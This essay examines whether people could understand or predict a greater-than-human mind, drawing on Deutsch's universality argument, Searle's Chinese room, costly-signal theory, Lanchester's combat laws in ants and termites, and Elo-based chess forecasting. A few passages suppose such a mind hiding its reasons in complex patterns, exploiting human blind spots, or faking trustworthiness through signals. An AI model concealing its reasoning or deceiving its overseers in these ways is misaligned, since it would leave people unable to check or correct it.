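The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, goes further than Hanson. The LessWrong essay *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reports his claim, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that humans can explain anything that can be explained. He calls people universal explainers and thinks a true artificial intelligence would be one too. On this view, a greater mind could be faster than ours and remember more, but we could understand anything it could. According to the notes to a podcast interview with him, *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, there is no categorical difference between us and a super-intelligent AI.

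Deutsch considers an explanation good if it accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary, according to *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity*. His best-known example is the seasons. A Greek myth attributes winter to the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter must spend part of each year in the underworld. The myth would explain winter just as well with a different goddess and a different grievance. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and changing its details would ruin it. Unlike the myth, it also implies that Australia has summer during the European winter.

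The computational fact behind Deutsch's view is universality, and a small example shows how it works. Write down a number in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, and give someone a card with these instructions:

- Start at the right-hand digit.
- If the digit is 0, change it to 1 and stop.
- If it is 1, change it to 0 and move one place to the left.
- If there is no digit left, write 1 and stop.

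Starting from 1011 (eleven), the person writes 1100 (twelve). The card adds one to any number, and the person can use it without knowing that. With other cards, the same person could multiply numbers or put a list of names in order. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine could carry out the instructions on any such card if someone wrote them on its tape. Such a machine is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

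To be universal, a system only needs to read and write symbols, move between them, and choose its next step from a fixed set of rules. A person with pencil and paper can do this, and so can an old mobile phone with some extra memory. Given enough time, the phone could finish any computation that the fastest computer in the world can carry out. So if a greater mind is a program, or something a program could simulate, a person could in principle carry out every step of its thinking.

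Sullivan argued that an old computer and a new one may differ enormously in speed and memory, but only something like a wristwatch differs from a computer in kind. He thought that only faith could support belief in a mind as far beyond ours as a computer is beyond a wristwatch. In a message that Hanson quotes, and that prompted *Incomprehensible Minds*, Sullivan found it almost incoherent to assume that a mind built on the principle of universality does something no universal machine can do.

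Deutsch uses the same fact to answer the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If we lack only speed or memory, Deutsch replies, computers can supply more, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that we lack something else, Deutsch takes him to be claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, and regards that as an appeal to the supernatural.

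The second half of the dilemma skips a step. If a greater mind has a good explanation that we can't grasp, the thing it explains is still explicable, just not by us, and nothing supernatural is involved. Deutsch has to show that any creature able to explain some things in his sense can explain everything. Universality alone can't show this, because the old phone is universal and has never explained anything. A reader in the discussion under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that Deutsch's own wording treats the two abilities as different. Another point raised there is that nobody could think of a counterexample, just as nobody could name a closed concept, so our failure to find one isn't much support for Deutsch.

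In a 1996 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky measured smartness by what a mind finds obvious, immediately or in hindsight, and by what it can invent and comprehend. Deutsch can agree that a greater mind would find more things obvious and invent things sooner, and need only deny that it would comprehend things we never could.

Differences between people are also a problem for Deutsch's view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel told him that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy. Patel said that people at this level couldn't find the expiry date on a driver's licence or total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about a quarter of the people at that level were immigrants who may still have been learning English. But some people with severe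 brain damage will never explain quantum computing, whatever help they get. Once Deutsch allows that the state of a person's brain can limit their understanding, he needs to explain why the design of the human brain couldn't do the same for everyone.

### Thirty-two million years

Patel also doubted that people could easily expand the speed and memory of their brains. The first half of Deutsch's dilemma depends on whether they can.

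Suppose a machine performs 10<sup>15</sup> steps a second, and a person works through them at one step a second, without sleeping. The person would need about 32 million years to work through one second of the machine's steps. Hanson's appeal to groups helps in theory, since eight billion people who shared the steps equally would need about 35 hours. In practice, most of them would be idle most of the time, because many steps can't begin until earlier ones have finished.

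In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the essayist Kevin Kelly objects that universality assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer or brain has. He argues that all thinking may be equivalent if we ignore time, but that in practice time can make a life-or-death difference.

Defenders can answer that understanding something late still counts as understanding it. A 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: The Singularity*, compares us to an 8086, an early personal-computer chip, trying to crack codes made by a much later chip that changes them every day. Each code is out of date by the time the old chip cracks it, but the chip has still cracked it. This answer works for explaining what a greater mind did last year, if a year is long enough, but understanding that comes late can't help us predict what that mind will do.

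Even with 32 million years, the person would be like the patient clerk described earlier, who could work through a program correctly without understanding any of its decisions. A reader of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says the same of his kindergarten self. He could have learned to shuffle the symbols needed for logic, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it. If he had forgotten a rule, he couldn't have worked it out again, and might not have noticed it was gone.

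The philosopher John Searle published a famous version of this case in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following an enormous book of rules. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some of his critics replied that the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese, though even they usually agree that the man doesn't. So if a person worked through a greater mind's program by hand, the whole system might understand things that the person didn't.

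Aaronson explained why computing time matters to questions like this in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He argued that the difference between a quick method and a hopelessly slow one often decides whether we would say that somebody knows something. Philosophers often treat that difference as a practical detail and ask only whether something can be computed at all. When Aaronson wrote, the largest known prime number was 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1. The description "the first prime after that" fits exactly one number, and a slow, simple search would find it. But nobody would say that we knew the number, because we had no practical way to get from the description to its digits.

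Someone who holds a complete copy of a greater mind's program is in much the same position. The program and its inputs determine everything the mind will conclude, but the person knows none of those conclusions. Universality shows that the person could eventually work them out, but Deutsch has to show much more than that.

### Explanations that save work

The defenders' best reply is that we can understand a result without following every step, because an explanation lets us skip most of them. Suppose the machine spends its second adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to 10<sup>15</sup>. Instead of repeating this for 32 million years, a schoolchild can pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Each pair adds up to 10<sup>15</sup> + 1, and there are 10<sup>15</sup>/2 pairs, so one multiplication gives the answer. The child also understands why the answer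 is right, which someone who had done all the adding might not.

A greater mind might often be able to shorten its reasons in the same way. It might simulate a billion winters before deciding to move a factory, then explain that the river floods about once a decade. We could check that against the town's records without running the simulations.

The steps can be shortened more in some cases than in others. The five-state machine described earlier, which runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, looks impossible to follow. In 1993 the mathematician Pascal Michel showed that it is in effect repeating a simple calculation, starting with 0. If the number divides exactly by three, the machine divides it by three, multiplies by five and adds six. If the remainder is 1, the machine drops the remainder, divides by three, multiplies by five and adds nine. If the remainder is 2, it stops. This produces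 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and eventually 12,284, where the process ends after fourteen calculations. Anybody can now follow in a few minutes what the machine does in 47 million steps. But we still do the calculations to learn where the sequence ends, and with a longer sequence of the same kind we might never finish.

Some things can hardly be shortened. Fewer than one in five hundred strings of a thousand binary digits have a description that is ten or more digits shorter, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. A greater mind's thoughts wouldn't be random strings, so we might still be able to summarise them. But a defender of unlimited human understanding can't assume that a process has a short explanation just because it follows definite rules.

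The most troubling case for defenders of the view that human understanding has no such ceiling is Vinge's creature with extraordinary intuition. Suppose it weighs a hundred million small clues, none of which matters much by itself, and concludes that a bank will fail. A complete account of its reasoning would be too long to read, and a short one, such as "the clues pointed that way," would be true but explain almost nothing. There may be no useful account of intermediate length, in which case people could learn that the creature is usually right about banks but not why.

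A short explanation might also exist but be impossible to find. A coded message, for example, looks like noise to anyone without the key. The discussion of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* mentions that things could be hidden from people in complex patterns, or that human blind spots could be exploited. A greater mind that wanted to hide its reasons could presumably do both. The defenders' case is therefore strongest for a mind that is willing to explain itself and whose reasons are short.

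### Kelly's many dimensions

Kelly's main argument in the same essay is that intelligence is not a single quantity, a point that doesn't depend on universality. A squirrel, he says, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, and a calculator excels at arithmetic, yet we don't think of either as cleverer than a person. No one has a scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

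If intelligence has many dimensions, the series from goldfish to human has no single direction, so we can't extend it to find the next mind. Hanson had used a milder version of this argument against Vinge. But if Kelly is right that no mind could be greater than ours, Hanson and Deutsch can't be right that we would understand one.

Kelly doesn't give us any reason to expect to understand minds that are merely different, either. The Technium essay suggests thinking of machines as artificial aliens, and the last entry in its long list of possible minds is one that uses quantum computing and whose logic we couldn't understand. Kelly also says that human minds aren't general-purpose, but a very specific type that evolved to help us survive on this planet. If he is right, that counts against Hanson and Deutsch, who both start from the premise that human thought is general.

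Kelly goes too far, though, in calling the comparison meaningless. There is no natural way to weigh a long jump against a javelin throw, but an athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon has beaten the others on any scoring system. Similarly, a mind that outperformed every human at nearly every kind of thinking would be greater than ours in a clear sense. Kelly doubts that anyone will build one, because every design involves trade-offs and a mind that does everything can't match specialists. Trade-offs do limit what a designer can get from a fixed amount of memory and time, but a machine with vastly more of both than a brain could lose to specialised machines at every task and still beat people at most of them.

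The many dimensions of intelligence matter even if such a mind is possible, because its lead over us would probably be uneven. We might follow its reasoning about a lawsuit without much trouble but fail to understand its mathematics.

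## The case from principles shared by all living things

If a building has only one exit, we can predict that a mouse, a child and a professor who want to get out will all use it. We don't need to know how any of them thinks, because the prediction comes from the layout of the building. The prediction would be just as reliable for a greater-than-human mind that wanted to get out, unless that mind could make a second exit.

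Sceptics and their opponents mostly argue about whether we could follow a greater mind's reasoning, but we can also consider the situation it would be in. Some behaviour follows from the problem a creature faces and depends very little on its intelligence. If ants, birds and people behave alike when they face the same problem, despite enormous differences in intelligence, a greater mind facing it might do the same.

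Courtship and territorial fighting are good tests of this idea because very different kinds of animals engage in them and simple mathematical models describe both.

### What a butterfly gets right about people

Hal Finney (1998), a programmer who took part in the debate on the Extropians list, started from a harsher version of the goldfish analogy. People often said that a greater mind would be to us as we are to insects, so we would understand nothing about its world, just as insects understand nothing about human society.

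Finney replied that insects probably don't understand anything, so we can't learn much from their ignorance of us about how far understanding can reach. He argued that they do have a rough model of the world built into their instincts. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. It instinctively treats a person as a large moving thing that may be dangerous, which is correct, though limited, since some people do chase butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time with models that are no richer. Finney concluded that we might predict a few simple things about greater minds even if we couldn't imagine their mental life. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from general principles of selection might supply some of these predictions.

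The argument is a good reply to the view that prediction requires understanding. But lice and cockroaches are a biased sample, because they are among the species whose crude models happened to work. Those models also formed over many generations, as insects with worse ones died. People who met the first greater mind would not have gone through that selection.

Insects' models also fail when people do something new, as Vinge's remark about Paleolithic humans suggests they would. A butterfly will flee from a child with a net but not from a field a farmer has just sprayed with insecticide. Finney said insects' models capture the aspects of human behaviour they care about, but insecticide surely matters to a butterfly as much as a net does.

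People have one advantage over butterflies because they can try to work out beforehand which regularities ought to hold for any creature. They need principles that don't depend on having met the creature before.

### How a display can be honest

A peacock's tail probably makes it harder for him to escape from a tiger. Darwin explained such ornaments by their effect on mating. A male with a splendid tail may die sooner and still leave more offspring, because females prefer him. That didn't explain why females should trust the tail. If a sickly male could grow one just as easily, females would gain nothing by paying attention to it.

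Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how biologists tried to answer that question. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the tail is a handicap, and that females can rely on it because only a male of high quality could survive with it. In 1977 he added a different idea, that males adjust the size of their display to their condition because the same display burdens a weak male more than a strong one. Alan Grafen published mathematical models in 1990 in which honest displays evolve in this way. Such a display is a costly signal, meaning that it is informative because it burdens a poor-quality sender more than a good one.

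Suppose, for example, that a male of quality *q* has a display of size *s*. The display brings him a benefit of 2*s* by attracting mates, but it also does him *s*²/*q* of harm by using up food and attracting predators. His net gain is 2*s* − *s*²/*q*.

| Size of display | Net gain for a male of quality 1 | Net gain for a male of quality 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
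| 3 | −3 | 1.5 |

The weaker male does best with a display of 1 and the stronger male with a display of 2. For a male of quality *q* with a display of size *s*, a slight increase in the display adds benefit at a rate of 2 and loss at a rate of 2*s*/*q*. These rates are equal when *s* = *q*, so every male does best with a display equal to his quality, and a female can correctly judge his quality by the size of his display. If the male of quality 1 copied his rival's display, his net benefit would fall from 1 to 0.

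Birds don't have to calculate any of this. If the size of a male's tail depends on how healthy and well fed he is, males whose growth happens to follow the rule *s* = *q* will leave more offspring, and the rule will spread. The result depends on quality affecting how much a display reduces a male's fitness. If a display of size *s* reduced every male's fitness by *s*², all males would do best with a display of size 1, and a female could learn nothing about a male's quality from it.

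In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence had published almost the same model, but about people. An employer can't directly see how able an applicant is. Spence assumed that less able applicants need more money, time and effort to complete a long education. If so, abler applicants will choose more education, and employers can use it to identify them, even if nobody learned anything useful. Grafen thought that economists and biologists had little to learn from each other's models. Penn and Számadó consider his model and Spence's virtually identical, and the algebra supports this view.

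This match is the best support for the idea that the problem matters more than the cleverness of whoever faces it. Peacocks don't weigh their options as Spence's applicants do, but the same condition on signalling costs leads both to honest displays.

### What survives of the handicap principle

Penn and Számadó nevertheless want biologists to abandon the handicap principle. Zahavi maintained that signals are reliable because they are wasteful, and that they evolve because they handicap the signaller. Richard Dawkins objected that, on this reasoning, evolution should favour males with only one leg and one eye. Early mathematical models also failed to support Zahavi's 1975 version of the principle, partly because a female who chose a handicapped male would have offspring that inherited his handicap.

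Grafen announced that his models vindicated Zahavi, and leading critics, including Dawkins and John Maynard Smith, changed their minds. According to Penn and Számadó, this was a mistake, because the models support only Zahavi's 1977 idea. Under that idea, each male devotes as much to display as benefits him and no more, so nothing is wasted.

In the worked example, the stronger male loses 2 by displaying and the weaker male loses only 1. The weaker male stays honest because he would lose 4 with a display of size 2, as much as he would gain from it. Other models show that truthful animals can signal without any loss. In one by Magnus Enquist, which came before Grafen's, two animals that want the same piece of food can each signal that they are weak or strong, and the signal itself takes nothing from them. A weak animal that claims to be strong will scare off other weak animals but will sometimes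 have to fight a strong one. If it stands to lose more in those fights than it gains by bluffing, it does better to tell the truth.

Honesty can also come from differences in benefit. Suppose every chick in a nest loses *s*² by begging at level *s*, but food is worth more to a hungrier chick, so a chick with hunger *q* gains 2*qs*. The best level of begging is again *s* = *q*, so the parents can see which chick is hungriest even though the same level of begging causes every chick the same loss.

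So the claim that signals must handicap the sender to be reliable is false. It remains true that senders will tend to be honest if a false signal would leave them worse off than a true one. The mathematics is sound, but Penn and Számadó report that there is still no unequivocal evidence that any real animal signal works the way Grafen described. They also say that deception is common in nature. Anyone applying the principle to a greater mind would therefore have to show that a false signal would leave that mind worse off than a true one.

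### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations that relate the outcome of a fight between two groups to the size of each group and the strength of its individual members. *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* (Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, 2003) explains how biologists came to apply these equations to ants.

Suppose that one side has *A* fighters and the other has *B*. Each fighter on the first side kills opponents at the rate *a*, and each fighter on the second side at the rate *b*. In the open, where everybody can attack at once, each side's losses depend on how many enemies it faces and how effective they are:

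d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Both *aA*² and *bB*² therefore change at the rate −2*abAB*, so the difference between them stays constant throughout the battle. Whichever side starts with the larger value will still have fighters left when the other side has none. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a group's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of its members and to the square of their number.

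In a tunnel or a narrow pass, the fight may become a series of duels while the larger group's spare members wait their turn. Then *aA* and *bB* fall at the same rate, and the side with the larger value wins. Under this linear law, numbers and effectiveness count equally.

The two laws can give very different results. Suppose 200 fighters meet 100 equally good ones and both sides fight to the end. In single combats, each side loses 100, so the larger side has 100 left. In the open, the larger side has the square root of 200² − 100² left, which is about 173, so it loses only 27. It starts by killing twice as fast as the smaller side, and its advantage grows as the smaller side shrinks. A side outnumbered two to one therefore needs fighters who are twice as effective to have an even chance in single combats, and four times as effective to have one in the open.

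Lanchester devised his equations for human armies with modern weapons, but they contain nothing about human minds. In 1993 the biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge suggested that the equations might explain why army ants attack in huge numbers with workers smaller than their prey. Scientific American's *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare* describes how marauder ants put small workers in the front line, which limits deaths among larger workers that take more resources to raise. Ancient states similarly put conscripted farmers in front of elite troops. In *Ant societies rose by trading individual protection for collective power*, a news article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, a biologist compares the evolution of less protected ants to the replacement of armoured knights by archers.

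Parallels like these are easy to find after the fact. They would be stronger evidence if the equations also correctly predicted who dies in real fights.

### Ants, termites and a video game

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons wrote in 2003 that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested whether Lanchester's models correctly predict casualties in animal fights. Data from human wars generally didn't support Lanchester's square law, even for battles in which one side could concentrate its attacks.

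They also gave two reasons to expect Lanchester's equations to fit ants poorly. Lanchester assumed that a weapon kills enemies but does nothing to protect its owner, which is roughly true of a gun, but an ant that is better at biting is probably also better at avoiding bites. Ten archers can also hit as many people in a minute whether they face forty opponents or a hundred, while ants have to bump into each other before they can fight, so the size of both groups affects how quickly each one loses members. If the equations fully include both facts, a side facing twice its number needs fighters only about 1.4 times as effective, instead of four times.

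Clifton, Lewis and colleagues later ran one of the missing tests, reported in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (2022). They took workers from six colonies of a Costa Rican termite, painted their abdomens to mark their colony, and put fifty at a time in a small dish, either 25 against 25 or 40 against 10. The square law predicts that, if all the termites fight equally well, a group of 40 would lose only one or two while killing 10. In 27 battles, the larger group had an advantage, but a smaller one than the law predicts.

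The researchers also filmed the battles and found that each termite became a better killer when it had nestmates nearby. A pair may do more than twice the damage of one fighter if, for example, one holds the opponent while the other bites. Larger numbers therefore gave a more than proportional advantage, as in Lanchester's square law, but not for the reason he had supposed.

In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) separately tested Franks and Partridge's prediction that open ground favours numbers and broken ground favours strength. They began with the video game Age of Empires II. On a featureless map, a small force of strong knights could defeat up to 50 weaker swordsmen. On a map where water forced the swordsmen into narrow gaps, nine knights could defeat up to 70. In *Ant warfare*, an article for general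 readers, they say that the game's battles clearly followed Lanchester's laws although nobody had explicitly programmed them to.

They then used real ants. Australian meat ants are about 8 millimetres long and always beat the 2-millimetre Argentine ant in single combat. The researchers put 20 meat ants in plastic containers with up to 200 Argentine ants. Some containers were bare, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor to make lanes. More meat ants died as the number of opponents grew, but fewer died in the containers with lanes.

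The effect was in the direction Franks and Partridge predicted. But according to Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles*, the meat ants killed every Argentine ant in every battle, even when outnumbered ten to one. So the experiment shows that terrain affected the winners' losses, but not that it can change who wins. It also didn't test whether strength rises with the exact square of numbers.

Another study, *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, matched fire-ant colonies that had the same total weight but workers of different sizes. Among colonies with many small workers, deaths did not differ significantly between fights in open arenas and fights in tubes, although under Lanchester's laws small workers should do worse in tubes.

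Together, the experiments support a rough principle that a larger group has an advantage, and can make more use of it where it can surround its opponents. The exact equations fit less well, even for ants. This matters for the argument about greater minds because the principle that holds across species is vaguer than the equation that squares group size.

### Contests that stop short of war

Many rival groups never fight to the end. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons mention that lions and some ants are less likely to attack when their opponents greatly outnumber them. The probable loser can then withdraw with little harm, and the prospect of greater harm settles the dispute without a full battle.

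The biologist Bert Hölldobler described how honey ant colonies in the deserts of the American Southwest compete for ground. Hundreds of workers from each of two rival colonies may gather for what he called a tournament. They walk on stiff, outstretched legs with their abdomens raised. When two opponents meet, they circle and drum on each other with their antennae until one gives way, and then both look for another opponent. Few ants die, but if one colony is much stronger, its workers may raid the other nest, kill or drive out the queen, and carry off the young.

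A tournament between ant colonies follows the logic of both mating displays and battle. Each colony needs to know how strong the other is. A weak colony would gain by appearing strong, but strength is hard to fake because a colony of two hundred workers can't send five hundred. Human governments hold military parades for a similar reason, though they can fake strength more easily than ants can, and have sometimes paraded missiles that didn't work.

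A honey ant colony's behaviour makes sense because a fight would harm both sides and each has some way of judging who would win, even though nobody thinks an ant understands deterrence. The same conditions can arise for lions and governments, and they might also arise for two greater minds.

### From Earth to other planets

All these examples come from one planet, and all the animals in them are related. Ants and people might behave alike because they inherited something from a common ancestor. If so, their likeness would not be evidence about a mind that doesn't share that ancestor.

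Evolution has produced the same arrangements more than once, which makes that explanation less likely. Termites are a kind of cockroach and ants are descended from wasps, but each group separately evolved large colonies with sterile workers that fight for territory. Biologists call this convergent evolution and usually explain it by the similar problems the animals faced.

Arik Kershenbaum, a zoologist at Cambridge, extended this reasoning to other planets in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020). He argues that natural selection is the only process we know of that can produce complex life without a designer, so complex life anywhere would almost certainly have arisen that way. Aliens that had to find energy, avoid being eaten and deal with each other would face many of the same problems as animals on Earth. Kershenbaum therefore thinks we can say a good deal about how aliens would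 behave, including that many would move, communicate and live in groups. He is much less willing to guess what they would look like.

If he is right, his conclusions apply to greater minds that evolved. An alien might outperform every human at most kinds of thinking and still descend from creatures that competed for food. His argument is based on the alien's ancestry, so it doesn't require a scale of intelligence.

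We can't yet test this argument against any alien life, and every case of convergence we know of involves animals with much the same chemistry. A mind that evolved could also have later redesigned itself. People already use contraception, which natural selection would hardly have favoured in our ancestors, and a cleverer species could depart much further from what we would expect from its evolutionary history.

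### What has to hold for a greater mind

Extending these principles upward requires conditions that differ from one principle to another, but three of them come up repeatedly.

Something has to push behaviour towards whatever is beneficial. For peacocks this is natural selection, and for Spence's applicants it is deliberate choice. A greater mind would presumably be at least as good at choosing as they are, so in this respect greater intelligence strengthens the argument. An ant colony with outdated instincts may attack when it ought to retreat, but a better reasoner will make that mistake less often. If a problem has one best solution, we may be able to predict a greater mind more reliably than an ant.

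There also have to be rivals, or at least somebody whose response matters. A peacock with no peahens and no other peacocks would gain nothing from his tail. The rivals must also want something scarce, because two colonies with unlimited food and space have no reason to fight.

A greater mind might escape these conditions by finding a way to avoid the fight. Even ants do this in small ways. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons list colonies that beat their rivals by finding food sooner, by foraging at temperatures the rivals can't stand, or by trapping the rivals inside their nests. A mind with far more ideas would have far more ways to avoid fighting. It might find another source of the scarce resource, or learn to do without it.

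It might also make display unnecessary. Costly signals are useful only when quality is hidden. Spence's employers, for example, would ignore education if they could measure ability directly. If greater minds were programs that could inspect each other's code, they might do that instead of relying on signals. They might not learn much that way, though, since a program can be hard to understand even when every line is visible.

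The honesty principle has a particular weakness when the receivers are human. Suppose a greater mind tries to persuade us that it is trustworthy by doing something that would be prohibitively hard for a lying person, such as writing a thousand pages of careful argument. This would be a reliable signal only if it would also have been hard for a greater mind that was lying, and a greater mind may have written the pages in a second, whether it was honest or not. In courtship, females have judged males over many generations, and those who trusted displays that took little effort tended to leave fewer offspring. We, however, would have to estimate how much effort a signal took for a mind unlike any we had dealt with.

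### Knowing the form without the content

If the conditions hold, we can predict something about the broad pattern of a greater mind's behaviour, but not much about the details.

The formula *s* = *q* applies to both peacocks' tails and university degrees because it leaves out what is being displayed. A brilliant zoologist who knew everything about peacocks and nothing about people could predict that people would show off things others found hard to copy, but she could not deduce that universities exist. Similarly, we might predict that greater minds with hidden abilities and conflicting interests would find some way to demonstrate what they can do, but have no idea how they would do it.

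Even the formula depends on assuming that the benefit is 2*s* and the cost is *s*²/*q*. With other benefits and costs, the best display would be different, and we would not know the benefit or the cost for a greater mind.

Lanchester's laws have the same gap. In the open, a side outnumbered a hundred to one needs fighters ten thousand times as effective to match its enemy. That is useful if we know how effective the fighters are, but one invention can multiply the figure overnight, and nobody could have derived the atomic bomb from Lanchester's equations. If people ever had to judge their chances against a greater mind, they would most need to know its effectiveness, which would depend on what it could think of.

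This limit is real, but a forecast about form can still be useful. Someone who knows that well-matched rivals have reason to size each other up before they fight will watch for that, and may notice it even when they do it in an unfamiliar way. Finney's claim was about as modest. He thought we could predict some aspects of greater minds' behaviour without coming anywhere near their thoughts.

### Designed minds and minds without rivals

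The argument is weakest for an engineered mind, because its wants needn't resemble those of anything that evolved. Peacocks court and ants defend territory because their ancestors left more descendants by doing so. A chess program has no urge to do either, although it plays chess far better than any person. A designer could in principle build a greater mind that had no interest in surviving or winning.

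Selection might still act on designed minds. If people make many versions of a program and keep copying the ones they like, whatever makes people like a version will become more common, whether or not the designers intended it. In the 1998 debate, John Clark said that an artificial intelligence's evolution would be Lamarckian, meaning that it could pass on improvements acquired during its lifetime. He therefore expected it to change very fast. Faster evolution doesn't undermine the principles, which require only that advantageous traits spread. But people would be doing much of the selecting, so the advantageous traits might be the ones that please customers, and peacocks and ants aren't a good guide to those.

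A designed mind might also compete to achieve its goal, whatever that is. If it needs energy or materials that others also want, it has rivals even though nobody designed it to be competitive. This is part of what writers on artificial intelligence call instrumental convergence. The case for competition then depends on the mind's goals and circumstances rather than on any similarity to living things.

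Some greater minds could resemble ants more than people. Lymbery and colleagues point out in *Ant warfare* that most animals don't wage war on a human scale, because an individual gains little by risking its life for a cause in which it may have no direct stake. Worker ants are sterile, so their evolutionary future depends on the colony. Vinge expected greater minds to be able to copy and merge pieces of themselves. A copy that shared all the aims of the original might accept its own destruction as readily as a worker ant does. If so, ant colonies could be a better guide to such a mind than human soldiers, who mostly want to survive.

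The models of display and battle would not apply to a mind with no rivals. Its energy would still be limited and its calculations would still take time, so we could expect it to avoid using either on things that didn't further its aims. If it needed people's help, we would be its audience, and it would have some reason to convince us of its intentions, honestly or not. If it didn't need us, we could not predict how it would spend its time from the behaviour of ants or peacocks.

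## Predicting goals and results without predicting the moves

A friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He has no idea which way she will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive in time for his flight. He would be just as confident if she lived in another district and made completely different turns.

The example comes from Yudkowsky's blog post *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). We usually predict by working forward from the present, as astronomers do with the planets. The passenger can't do that, because he doesn't know the streets or even where in the city the drive began. Instead, he relies on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

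If we could predict a greater-than-human mind in the same way, we might be fairly sure what it will achieve but unsure what it will do next. Arbital calls this kind of uncertainty about a more capable agent *Vingean uncertainty*. The name honours Vinge, but the idea contradicts his stronger statements, because it implies that a greater mind's future is partly knowable.

### Good surprises and bad ones

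Yudkowsky, who says he plays about two games of chess a year, imagined a computer opponent in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). In each position, he estimates how likely the former world champion Garry Kasparov would be to make each legal move, and the computer picks a move at random using those probabilities. His expectations about each move are therefore the same as they would be if he were playing Kasparov. Yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

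Suppose Yudkowsky gives a 60 per cent chance to a knight move, 39 per cent to castling and 1 per cent to giving up the queen. If the computer gives up its queen, it has randomly drawn a move that Yudkowsky had good reason to think terrible, and he will probably win. If Kasparov gives up his queen, he has compared that move with the other two and preferred it, so he has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed, and Yudkowsky will probably lose.

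Believing that Kasparov is good at chess and trying to win helps people predict the result of a game in a way that guesses about his next move don't, because nobody can work out all the ways the game might continue. Someone who could would need only the probability of each move in each position to calculate the chance of each result.

A reader pointed out in the discussion that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, and that each surprising move by such an opponent makes you more confident that you will win. A strange act by a greater mind might likewise be brilliant or a malfunction, and we would need other evidence of the mind's abilities to judge which was more likely.

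Other readers doubted that this has much to do with minds. Nobody can predict a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. In the discussion under *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later reposting, a commenter made the same point about coins. We can't predict a single toss, but we can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads.

The total of the coin tosses follows from the odds on each toss, but the random opponent shows that the odds on each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict the result. A better comparison, from the same discussion as the pinball, is a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are there. The thermostat adjusts what it does to reach a fixed result, as the driver does when she finds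 a road closed. If such a simple device can be predictable in this way, we don't need to share an agent's thoughts to make this kind of prediction.

### Eight hundred rating points

Chess players can put numbers on their forecasts with the Elo rating system, which Arpad Elo devised. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. According to the formula that Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, uses, a player with rating *A* can expect this many points per game against a player with rating *B*:

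1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*B* − *A*)/400</sup>)

If the opponent's rating is 800 points higher, the exponent is 2 and the expected score is 1/101, or about one point in 100 games.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected points in 100 games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 200 | 24 |
| 400 | 9 |
| 800 | 1 |

The weaker of two chess players can predict that she will probably lose, but she can't predict the moves that will beat her. Someone who has never learned the rules could make the same prediction from the two players' ratings.

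The formula is not exact. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared it with 1.54 million games rated by FIDE, the international chess federation. Players rated 240 points above their opponents should have scored 80 per cent but scored about 76. At gaps of 700 to 900 points, the favourites typically scored 98 to 100 per cent, so the forecast for an 800-point gap was about right. Sonas found that the curve had the right shape but the ratings were too spread out. When he shrank every gap by a sixth, the formula fitted the results well.

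Sonas (2024) later found that the problem had worsened, with favourites 200 points ahead scoring 68 per cent instead of the 76 per cent expected under the formula. In March 2024 FIDE raised the ratings of weaker players to bring results back into line with the formula. A player rated 1500, for example, moved up to 1700. Even in a game with fixed rules and millions of recorded results, people had to keep checking what results a given difference in rating would produce.

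Nobody has a record like that for a greater mind. We might see it solve many hard problems and still not know how well it would run a government, just as we can't tell from a chess player's rating whether they can drive.

The forecast also depends on what the stronger player wants. If Kasparov plays a friend's young daughter and wants to encourage her, she may well win. His skill even makes her victory more certain, because he knows how to lose without her noticing.

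Skill also doesn't help where there is no way to succeed. A child who has learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly can draw against any mind. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore applies the claim that we can't predict a cleverer agent's exact moves only to domains too complicated for perfect play.

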